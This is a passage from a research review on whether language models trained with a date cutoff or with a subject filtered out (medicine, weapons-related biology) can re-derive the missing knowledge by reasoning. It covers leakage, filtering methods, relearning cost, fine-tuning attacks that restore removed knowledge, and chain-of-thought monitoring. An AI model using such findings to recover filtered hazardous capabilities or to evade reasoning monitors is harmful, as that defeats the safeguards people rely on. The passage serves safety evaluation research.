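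Models trained on modern web text did far better, though the historical models improved slowly as they grew. Every correct program from a historical model was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, so that *x* becomes *c*. Talkie had to write the decoding function, which it did by copying the code and changing one plus sign to a minus.

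Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That seems fair, but it falls far short of reinventing anything, because people had used such ciphers for centuries before 1930 and the prompt supplied the Python. The test mostly measures how well a model learns an unfamiliar notation from examples.

They also suggest testing models on later inventions, such as xerography, the process behind the photocopier, but they report no results. Xerography would be a more useful target for a safety test than general relativity because it combines effects that were already known. Chester Carlson put an electric charge on a plate whose coating conducted electricity only in the light. When an image of a page was projected onto the plate, the charge drained from the bright areas, and powder then stuck to the dark ones. By 1930, scientists knew that light makes selenium conduct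 better and that powder clings to a charged surface. A model that had read about both effects could in principle reach the invention, although a program could not check its answer as easily as it could check an algorithm.

### Later text with early dates

When asked who was US president in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his laws. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A model trained only on text up to 1930 might have predicted that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president, but it could not have worked out the names of his laws. Talkie gave the wrong years for two of the laws, so even partly wrong answers can reveal *temporal leakage*, the presence of text from after the cutoff.

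Text from after the discovery gets into the corpus mainly through faulty dates. A library catalogue may give a modern document an old date, or an old book may carry a later introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus with a classifier that searched for short word sequences typical of later writing, but it missed some.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found another cause of leakage while building TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. Their largest source dates some journals and other series by the year publication began, so a journal founded in 1890 could pass the filter along with its volumes from after 1913. They traced two of the model's leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes misdated in this way.

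To measure leakage, they collected 2,344 historical events from between 1700 and 2025 and calculated how surprising a model found each description:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length in bytes}}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to the text. A 50-byte description with a probability of $2^{-60}$ scores 1.2 bits per byte. Average surprise rose around each historical model's cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while for a modern model it was nearly flat. This is good evidence that the cutoffs broadly worked, but it cannot rule out leakage of particular facts, which would not show up in an average.

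Luo and colleagues therefore also questioned the models about 1,744 of the events, and an AI judge marked the answers. The more accurate of TypewriterLM's two conversational versions gave the right year and other correct details for 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. But it did so for only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, most of which were presumably covered in its training text. A model that recalls so little of the text it was meant to be trained on will also reveal little of the later text that leaked in. Talkie did better on earlier events, at 34.5%, and scored 0.0% on later ones, although its own makers had found that it had information about the United Nations, which was founded after its cutoff.

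A study of re-derivation needs a narrower check than a score based on hundreds of events. One modern footnote about relativity in a reprinted physics book would barely affect that score, but it could ruin an experiment on relativity. The experimenters should ask the model about arbitrary details of the discovery being studied, such as the island of Príncipe, where astronomers tested Einstein's theory during an eclipse in 1919.

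### Scanning errors and modern judges

All the pre-1931 text in the training corpus comes from scans, and older text-recognition software makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on the software's raw output learned with 30% of the efficiency of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. These mistakes probably damage formulas more than ordinary prose, which would be a particular handicap in physics.

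Newer recognition systems are built on AI models. They make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts into the old text. The makers of a historical model must therefore choose between text with more errors and a greater risk of leakage. Talkie's team chose the older software and is developing its own recognition system that avoids modern knowledge.

The next difficulty is teaching the model to hold a conversation. Ordinary training examples are full of modern knowledge, so Levine and colleagues started with question-and-answer pairs built from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers, trained Talkie towards the answers Claude judged better, and finished with conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier, smaller version wrote in the style of internet lists.

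This influence is visible in the style of the answers, but a modern judge may also favour answers because they are correct by modern standards, which is much harder to detect. In the test by Luo and colleagues, Talkie answered 2.9% of the questions about earlier events fully correctly before conversational training and 34.5% afterwards. Most of this gain probably came from learning to answer questions at all, but the comparison cannot rule out some help from the modern models.

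TypewriterLM's training data followed a stricter rule. Each training answer had to come from a passage written before 1913, and could use only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected any answer that broke the rule. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and people checked them for later knowledge. TypewriterLM then learned from these examples to write questions itself, which produced 287,860 more question-answer pairs.

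This keeps out modern words and most modern facts, and the resulting models follow instructions about as well as GPT-1900, whose conversational training used answers written freely by modern models. But old words can still express new ideas. Newton, for example, had all the vocabulary needed to state the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. The risk seems small for TypewriterLM, because the answers stay close to the historical passages.

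### Models that are too weak

Leakage casts doubt on a historical model's successes. The model's failures are also hard to interpret, because it lacks general skill as well as the target knowledge. Luo and colleagues gave several models two sets of school science questions. Most of the questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Easier questions | Harder questions |
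|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 was no better than chance on the harder questions. There is no reason to expect it to discover relativity, so its failure to do so is almost no evidence about whether models can re-derive missing knowledge. It can also handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, including the prompt, which is a small fraction of what the models in the algorithm experiment had for reasoning.

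These models do poorly even on questions drawn from their own period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from texts published between 1831 and 1930, the period best covered by Talkie's training data. When models wrote their own answers to the benchmark's knowledge and inference questions, Talkie's conversational version scored 22.6 out of 100, a small modern model with 7 billion parameters scored 25.5, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1. Some of these questions come from period textbooks on subjects such as mathematics and engineering, so Talkie's low score is not only due to its lack of modern knowledge.

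Larger historical models might help. Levine and colleagues hoped to release one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, in the summer of 2026. But in September, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, still described Talkie as one of the largest available. They used it in a psychology experiment and kept the main task short, partly because Talkie has trouble staying coherent in long conversations. A long derivation would be even harder for it. No historical-cutoff model has yet clearly re-derived a major discovery.

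### What a twin can settle

Talkie has a modern counterpart with the same design and the same amount of training computation, but trained on web text. The modern model scored higher on standard tests, although removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved its lead on knowledge questions. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy.

The twin helps to separate the limits of a model's size from the effects of its training text. If both models fail at a kind of reasoning that neither was trained on, the text is probably not the main cause. Unlike a twin trained on an invented corpus, this one cannot isolate the effect of the missing discovery, because almost all of its training text differs from the historical model's, with cleaner spelling and plenty of computer code. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from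 a historical one only in its cutoff. The twin is also no use as a comparison on relativity itself, because its training text contains the answer.

The wording of the test even affects which model scores higher. When Underwood and colleagues also scored models by the probability they gave to correct answers taken from period texts, Talkie beat its twin by 44.0% to 34.1% on knowledge and inference questions. Luo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rewrote a test of everyday common sense in 19th-century prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

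Two historical models with neighbouring cutoffs would make a better pair. Both would be trained on similarly scanned text in a similar style, but only the later model's text would cover the discovery. The Ranke-4B family of models, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, shows that building such pairs is practical. If the later model cannot explain the discovery and use it in a simple problem, the earlier model's failure to find it is uninformative.

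Another control would use a puzzle new to every model, such as the fictional chemistry with its observations in the prompt. A historical model that finds the law in this puzzle has at least some of the required skill, so its failure on a real discovery would be more informative.

These controls can identify a model that is too weak, but the supply of old text limits how much stronger its makers can make it. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, which they think would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and that version is far behind the models whose safety is now in question.

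A later cutoff would ease the shortage. Researchers in finance have already trained small models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024. Any current model can also be tested on discoveries made after its training ended, and its training text has none of the defects of scanned text. But experimenters are then limited to whatever people discover in the following months. Filtering a single subject out of modern text lets them choose what the model must re-derive and keep the rest of what a capable model needs to learn.

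## Training a model with a whole subject filtered out

Filtering out a subject such as medicine is harder than filtering by date, because the filter has to identify medical content wherever it appears, including in textbooks, novels and news reports about floods. What the model could later re-derive depends partly on how the filter finds this text and what replaces it in the training data.

### Finding the text

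Filtering with a keyword list takes the least compute. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model draw up the list from 24,453 documents on the target subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target.

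A classifier can take account of meaning, but it is hard to know how well it works. Chen and colleagues compared six methods for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write harmful and harmless examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the best classifier on these examples, but it was too expensive to run on a whole training corpus, so the team used a much smaller model that did almost as well. When they added a prompted classifier as a second check, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Researchers therefore can't rely on a classifier's test score alone and need to train a model on the filtered data to see what it knows.

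Both methods remove whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a filter that removes individual tokens, with the aim of removing medicine but keeping biology. One reason to filter individual tokens is that models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from short quotations in English documents.

To label tokens, the researchers used a tool that breaks down the internal activity of another model, Gemma 2 9B, into thousands of features, and found 600 that respond to medical content. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and the label could spread to neighbouring tokens that activated one of them less strongly. The filter could therefore catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of only its last word. Running the large model over the whole corpus would have taken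 too much computation, so the researchers trained a small classifier to imitate the labels. It disagreed with them on about 11% of tokens. Such errors matter a good deal, because filtering quickly became less effective when the researchers flipped some labels at random. Removing more text made up for this, but also made the model worse at other subjects.

### What the model reads instead

If a filtered model trains on less text than the unfiltered one, it may do worse for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues avoided this by starting from a larger pool of documents, so that they could train both models on the same number. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with others that the keyword list had flagged but a classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. These replacements also give the model more related science to reason from, so re-derivation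 would probably be easier for it than for a model given unrelated replacements, such as sports reports.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the removed subject, hoping to make the model even less capable. The false documents often raised its scores instead. The researchers suspect that text that resembled biology writing helped the model guess well on their tests.

A token filter can handle medical tokens within a sentence in two ways. With *loss masking*, the model still reads the tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. With *removal*, a placeholder replaces them. Loss masking is a poor choice for studying re-derivation because the model reads every medical sentence in the corpus and may absorb something from it, a possibility the researchers raise, citing *Connecting the Dots*. Removal still leaves clues in the surrounding words. From "She stayed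 in bed for a week with [hidden]", for example, the model can learn that the hidden word is something that keeps people in bed.

### Medicine as the target

The token-filtering researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. At the largest size, the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores on subjects outside biology and medicine did not fall noticeably. In free-form answers, they misused medical words, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

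The headline result is a *compute slowdown*, which compares the filtered model with unfiltered models of various sizes:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computation used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}.$$

Loss measures how badly a model predicts each next token of real text, so lower is better. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal.

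These factors are easier to picture as model sizes. The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$ times smaller, with some 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with 21 million parameters. This is smaller than any model in the study, so the exact factor depends on how the researchers extended the curve. But the token-filtered model predicted medical text worse than an unfiltered model of 61 million parameters, so it had clearly lost most of the subject.

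The slowdown grew with model size, and the researchers take this as a sign that filtering becomes more effective at scale. Part of this growth could come from how slowdown is measured, because the same gap in loss can give a larger slowdown when models are trained with more computation. Suppose an unfiltered model has a loss of 4.0 with 1 unit of computation, 3.5 with 10 units, 3.1 with 100 and 2.8 with 1,000. A filtered model trained with 10 units that is 0.5 worse has a loss of 4.0, which the unfiltered model reaches with 1 unit, so its slowdown is 10. A filtered model trained with 1,000 units that is also 0.5 worse has a loss of 3.3. The unfiltered model reaches 3.3 with about 32 units, roughly a thirty-second of the computation, so the slowdown is about 32.

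The researchers report that the gap in loss widened too. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medicine experiment with somewhat different settings and found less growth. The table gives the increase in loss on the correct answers to medical questions, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 |
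| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 3.04 |

The gap stayed about the same with document filtering and grew with token filtering. However, the largest model also had more of its text removed (20% of tokens instead of 15%), which may explain much of the last increase.

A simple classifier using the filtered models' internal activations could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model, but it was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models apparently represented medicine as a single unfamiliar region. That would be enough for them to learn to refuse medical questions, but it would give them little basis for re-deriving the removed knowledge.

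### The same trend in other subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments by Anthropic and AE Studio with removable knowledge, using models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. For the largest comparison, the researchers kept virology and filtered out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. They also measured loss in terms of computation, and larger filtered models fell further behind. The trend is less certain at 2 and 5 billion parameters, where they trained only one model of each kind.

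Roland and colleagues' tentative explanation is that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can learn from other text. They suggest that a larger model has already learned this, so more of its further progress on nuclear physics has to come from reading about nuclear physics.

The trend extends to models that don't process language. Maiwald and colleagues worked with protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden parts of the chains of amino acids that make up proteins. They filtered viral proteins out of the training data and trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the unfiltered models grew, they predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins better, and the correlation between their predictions and laboratory results rose by 0.196. For the filtered models it rose by only 0.071, or 36%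 as much, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

The 36% is as interesting as the shortfall, because these filtered models were trained on no viral proteins, yet the larger ones predicted viral mutations better than the smaller ones. Presumably they could apply more of what they had learned from other proteins. The filter in this comparison left in non-viral relatives of the viral proteins, which probably helped. A gap can therefore widen even while filtered models improve on the missing subject, if unfiltered models improve faster. A safety argument depends on how capable the filtered model becomes, regardless of how far it trails the unfiltered one.

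### Two studies of weapons-related knowledge

Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues filtered for precursor proxies and tested their models on WMDP. At Anthropic, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33.$$

The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points better than guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove and even less to re-derive.

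O'Brien and colleagues trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The stricter of their two filters removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. They found a serious flaw in the biology part of WMDP, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each answer separately so the model could not compare it with the others. The filtered models scored at chance on this version.

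Flaws like this would be worse in a study of re-derivation. A model with time to think can compare the options and choose the one that is longer or more carefully qualified than the rest. Its score would then rise with more reasoning, and it would look as though the model had worked out some biology.

The filtered models needed almost no reasoning to answer questions when they were given the relevant passage. Claude had written the 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers so that a non-expert could easily answer each one by reading the abstract. An additional safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented the model from finding answers in the passage, but it failed when the researchers also fine-tuned the model on the removed material.

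### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering removes every document the classifier flags, but the model still learns normally from the documents it misses. Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce the damage from missed documents by collecting the unwanted knowledge in one part of the model. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved some of its internal units for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved units. For articles that were clearly about something else, the researchers switched those units off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. Articles with uncertain labels could change any part of the model. After training, the researchers set the reserved units to zero.

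This works better than one might expect with imperfect labels, because once the reserved units begin to specialise, an unlabelled biology article changes mainly those units. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the unwanted knowledge, less of it leaked into the rest of the model as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. On Wikipedia, the method balanced removing biology against keeping other knowledge better than a filter that removed only biology articles or one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

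Roland and colleagues built a similar system with a small add-on module for each subject. When half of the training documents lacked labels, the model with its modules switched off predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A filtered model predicted that text about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

Putting a subject in a module that can be switched off is attractive for a re-derivation study because one training run produces both a model without the subject and a closely matched model that still has it. Filtering is cleaner, though, because switching off a module probably leaves some of its subject behind. In the Roland team's main experiment, half of the training steps on restricted subjects also updated the shared part of the model. If the model then answered a question about nuclear physics, it would be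 hard to rule out residual knowledge.

### The cost of teaching the subject again

Several of the studies also measured *relearning cost*, the amount of fine-tuning on the removed subject that a model needs before it matches an unfiltered one. Two of them give it in tokens:

| Study | Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million parameters | Unlearning | 13 million |
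| | Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| | Filtering out biology and nearby subjects | 92 million |
| | Removable units | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1,030 million parameters | Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| | Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| | Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| | Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million |

The two halves of the table differ by a factor of several hundred, mostly because the models had different targets. The biology model had to match a model trained on Wikipedia's biology articles. The medicine model had to match a general web-trained model at predicting medical research papers, and brief training on research papers probably teaches their style as well as their content. The amount of training needed to relearn a subject is useful for comparing methods within a study, but comparing it across studies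 makes little sense.

In the first half of the table, the unlearned model needed far fewer tokens to relearn the subject than the filtered models in the same study, which suggests that it still had much of the knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports the same pattern for medicine, where an unlearned model with 1.8 billion parameters needed 13 times fewer tokens than one trained with token removal. Anyone planning a re-derivation study could use this comparison as a check. If the model relearns the subject much faster than an otherwise identical model that was never trained on it, the removal was incomplete.

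Suppression, the method in the last row, is Glarou and Jaggi's own contribution. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered text, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The resulting model needed over 20 times as many tokens as one trained with document filtering alone, and about nine times as many as one trained with token filtering, which had removed medical passages more thoroughly. Since the token-filtered model had read almost no medicine, greater ignorance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Suppression probably also made medicine harder to learn. This is useful in a safeguard, but in a re-derivation study it could cause the same learned avoidance as in the algorithm experiment.

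The studies found different effects of model size on relearning. In the token-filtering experiments, larger language models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed relatively more. This may be partly because the larger language models were originally trained on more text, while the protein models were all trained on the same amount of data. The absolute amount of fine-tuning could therefore have risen with size in both cases.

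The fine-tuning needed to restore filtered knowledge would not stop a determined attacker with suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run costs about $50. Good training text may be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Because fine-tuning gives the model the missing knowledge, resistance to it shows that the model is slow to learn from supplied text but leaves open what it could work out alone.

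### No time to reason

None of these seven studies gave a model time to reason its way back to the removed subject. Most relied on prediction loss, for which the model must immediately assign each token a probability. The two WMDP studies asked for immediate answers. The token-filtering researchers came closest by having their largest models write free-form answers to health questions, but those models had only 1.8 billion parameters and no training in extended reasoning. In their discussion, the researchers do mention that reasoning could help other safeguards, because an advanced filtered model that had to reason at length about a forbidden subject would give a classifier more to detect in its chain of thought.

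An immediate answer can hide what a model is able to work out. Suppose a model has lost all of medicine but kept physics, including the rule that the steady flow of a liquid through a narrow pipe is proportional to the fourth power of the radius. If an artery narrows to half its radius and the pressure stays the same, the flow falls to

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

of its former value. (Real arteries are less tidy, but the estimate explains why a modest narrowing matters.) A model that had to answer at once might miss this, while a few lines of reasoning would be enough to find it. No amount of reasoning would tell the model that the quick health check for newborn babies is called the Apgar score.

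Adding the missing arm would take a filtered model and an unfiltered twin, both large enough to reason well. The researchers would train both to reason on mathematics and code, and would have to filter this training data too, because worked solutions from another model could bring medicine back in. They would then give both models derivable and arbitrary questions without tools or documents, once with an immediate answer and once with a long chain of thought. The result of interest is

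$$\text{gain from reasoning on derivable items} - \text{gain from reasoning on arbitrary items}$$

for the filtered model. Suppose reasoning raises its score from 28% to 55% on derivable items and from 26% to 29% on arbitrary ones. The 3-point gain probably comes from better guessing or from half-remembered facts, which would help on both kinds of question. The other 24 points would be good evidence of re-derivation, provided that the derivable questions were no easier to guess. The unfiltered twin would show whether the questions were answerable at all by a model of that size.

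### Whether larger models fill the gap

One participant in the online exchange between Jerry Wei's critics and defenders suggested that better models would infer what a filter removed. If the models tested here already did this, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models should shrink as the models get larger. Across models from 8 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap mostly widened, though it stayed level in Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models. This is evidence against the conjecture for small models that answer immediately.

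The result is weak evidence about models that reason. Working out a missing result takes several correct steps, and a model of 1 or 2 billion parameters with no reasoning training would struggle with that even in subjects it had read about. The benefit could appear only above some level of skill, in which case trends among small models wouldn't predict it. Prediction loss is also a poor measure of re-derivation, because much of a medical text consists of names, doses and conventions that a model can't derive.

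The gap may also stop widening for reasons unrelated to inference. On an exam, an unfiltered model eventually gets nearly everything right, and any further progress by the filtered model then narrows the gap. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* warns of a similar reversal, in which filtering works better up to some model size and then worse. It explains that a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip through the filter (residual knowledge) or from a few examples that it finds with a search tool (lookup). Re-derivation would be a third reason for such a reversal.

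Researchers could test the conjecture directly by training filtered models at several sizes and running the reasoning arm on each. If the conjecture is right, scores on derivable questions should rise with size much faster when the models can reason at length than when they must answer at once, and scores on arbitrary questions should stay low in both conditions.

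## Testing for re-derivation and scoring the result

In the medicine example, reasoning raised the filtered model's score by 24 points more on derivable questions than on arbitrary ones. This suggests the model re-derived some of the lost knowledge, but doesn't show how much. The model started from 28%. If it could reach only 60% when given a medical textbook, the 24 points would be three quarters of the possible gain. If it could reach 100%, they would be a third. Researchers therefore need to ask the same questions under several conditions, called arms.

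### Four arms and a set of control items

| Arm | What the model gets | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Its full knowledge and time to reason | Whether a model of this kind can answer the questions at all |
| After removal, immediate | No time to reason | What it still remembers, plus guessing |
| After removal, reasoning | A long chain of thought | Memory and guessing, plus re-derivation |
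| After removal, documents | The same time, plus texts on the removed subject | What it could do with the knowledge restored |

The documents should contain the removed knowledge but not the answers. In the sundial study, they would explain the hour-line rule, and the questions would ask for angles at latitudes that the documents don't mention. If the model still scores far below the original model, the removal has probably damaged its ability to use the knowledge. The step-by-step hints in the algorithm experiment come close to a document arm, but that experiment had no immediate-answer arm and no control items, which are questions about arbitrary facts that reasoning should not help with. In the sundial study, a control item could ask for the name for a bowl-shaped dial.

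The rest of the prompt should stay the same in every arm, because even a small change can affect the scores. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons without being told to, to think step by step raised its recall of facts by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two tests. On mathematics problems, the same instruction made three models less accurate. If only one arm had this instruction, it could raise that arm's control score and lower its derivable score.

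### The recovery fraction

One way to combine the arms is a *recovery fraction*:

$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{\text{reasoning score} - \text{immediate score}}{\text{document score} - \text{immediate score}}.$$

The score is 0 if reasoning adds nothing and 1 if reasoning helps as much as the documents do. It differs from the recovery rate in the algorithm experiment. The formula illustrates one way to score such a test, and the field has no established standard.

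Suppose that in the sundial study the model gets 12% of the derivable items right immediately, 41% with reasoning and 83% with documents. The recovery fraction is

$$\frac{41 - 12}{83 - 12} = \frac{29}{71} \approx 0.41.$$

Now suppose that reasoning also raises the score on control items, from 6% to 15%. Reasoning is then probably drawing out residual memory. If it does the same on the derivable items, 9 of the 29 points are memory too, and the corrected fraction is

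$$\frac{29 - 9}{71} = \frac{20}{71} \approx 0.28.$$

With 200 questions of each kind, chance alone would give this fraction a 95% interval of about ±0.14, assuming the scores are independent. A study of this size could show that some re-derivation took place, but it could hardly distinguish a fraction of 0.2 from one of 0.35.

### How reasoning helps memory

The correction assumes that reasoning aids recall equally on both kinds of item. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning affects recall in three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. They asked the models 2,000 factual questions, most of which involved a single fact, and sampled up to 100 answers to each. Reasoning consistently increased the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on one of the two question sets.

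Part of the benefit came from producing more text, which gives a model more computation before it answers. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Most of the benefit came from the model writing down related facts, which made the missing fact easier to retrieve. In the sundial study, a model might arrive at *scaphe* this way after listing ancient instruments and Greek words for vessels.

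The filler text would make a useful fifth arm, because any improvement it produces can't come from a written derivation. However, this arm would not measure the effect of related facts.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that reasoning helps equally with all facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it without reasoning when shown the text that preceded it on the page. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the model could not otherwise produce, but only 5–20% of the facts that were not stored. The gains also varied with the popularity of the page and the order of the question. Gemini 3 Pro improved by 20.1 points on facts from rarely visited pages and by 11.3 on facts from popular ones. GPT-5 improved by 19 points when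 the question reversed the order of the original text and by 12 when it followed that order.

Differences this large would change the result of the sundial study. If reasoning aided recall twice as much on the derivable items as on the controls, memory would account for 18 points and the fraction would fall to 11/71, or 0.15. If it aided recall half as much, the fraction would be 0.35. The control items should therefore match the derivable ones in how often the original training text mentioned them and the direction of the question. The researchers could also show the model a page from a sundial manual, cut off just before the formula. If the model writes the formula immediately, they should suspect that the formula survived the removal.

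The immediate-answer arm also has a weakness, because a model can do some reasoning without writing it down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that the length of task models can complete this way, measured in human working time, doubles every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. In the sundial study, the model's immediate score was 12% on derivable items and 6% on controls. If silent derivation explains the whole difference, the formula wrongly treats 6 points of re-derivation as memory. Counting those points as re-derivation gives 26/77, or 0.34. This error will grow as models get better at silent reasoning, so a study should report all the raw scores alongside any fraction.

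### Attempts and other budgets

A model with a success rate $p$ on each independent attempt reaches the target at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The chance that every attempt fails shrinks with each new one, so coverage grows with the number of attempts even though the model has not improved:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
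|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 12% | 63% |

Across a set of targets, coverage usually grows more slowly than the average success rate suggests. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that coverage rose with the number of attempts along a fairly regular curve for most tasks and models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used its data on 128 mathematics problems to explain the curve. On each problem, the chance of continued failure fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. But a few problems had such low success rates that they stayed unsolved through a very large number of attempts, which slowed the growth of average coverage.

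A report should give the success rate for each target and the number of attempts, as the algorithm experiment did, because two models with the same average success rate can differ in how many targets they reach. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on every target will almost certainly reach them all after 128 attempts at each. If another model succeeds 20% of the time on half the targets and never on the rest, its average is also 10%, but it can reach only half of them.

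Coverage also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out that without a reliable checker, a user has to choose among the attempts, for example by taking the most common answer. If the model's most common answer is wrong, more attempts make the user more likely to choose it. A model that draws the correct hour lines once in 50 attempts has re-derived the rule, but a user who can't test the dials won't know which one to trust. A safety test should therefore report both coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answer.

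Researchers should also test a range of limits on reasoning length, because a single limit could miss the model's best performance. In the filler-text experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the benefit on one set of questions grew up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined, though real reasoning may behave differently. Researchers should also report how many attempts ran out of tokens, since those attempts don't show that the model was unable to find the answer.

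Tools can let a model look up what it is supposed to re-derive. Even a code interpreter, which only runs what the model writes, can do this, because Python's standard library includes a function for the greatest common divisor. A model that has lost Euclid's algorithm could call that function instead of re-deriving the algorithm. A team that allows an interpreter would have to remove such functions first.

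The effect of a checker depends on how much it reveals. If it only reports whether an answer is right, each round gives the model another guess, so it can solve a four-option question by the fourth try. If it also reports the correct angle for each failed sundial, the model can fit a formula to the numbers without working out the geometry. Results with hints need a separate score for each hint level, as in the algorithm experiment.

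### When every attempt fails

For an inability argument, the most welcome result is a target that the model never reaches. In the algorithm experiment, this often meant 0 successes in 128 attempts. The true success rate could still be above zero, and the highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce 128 failures in a row 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{128} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/128} \approx 0.023.$$

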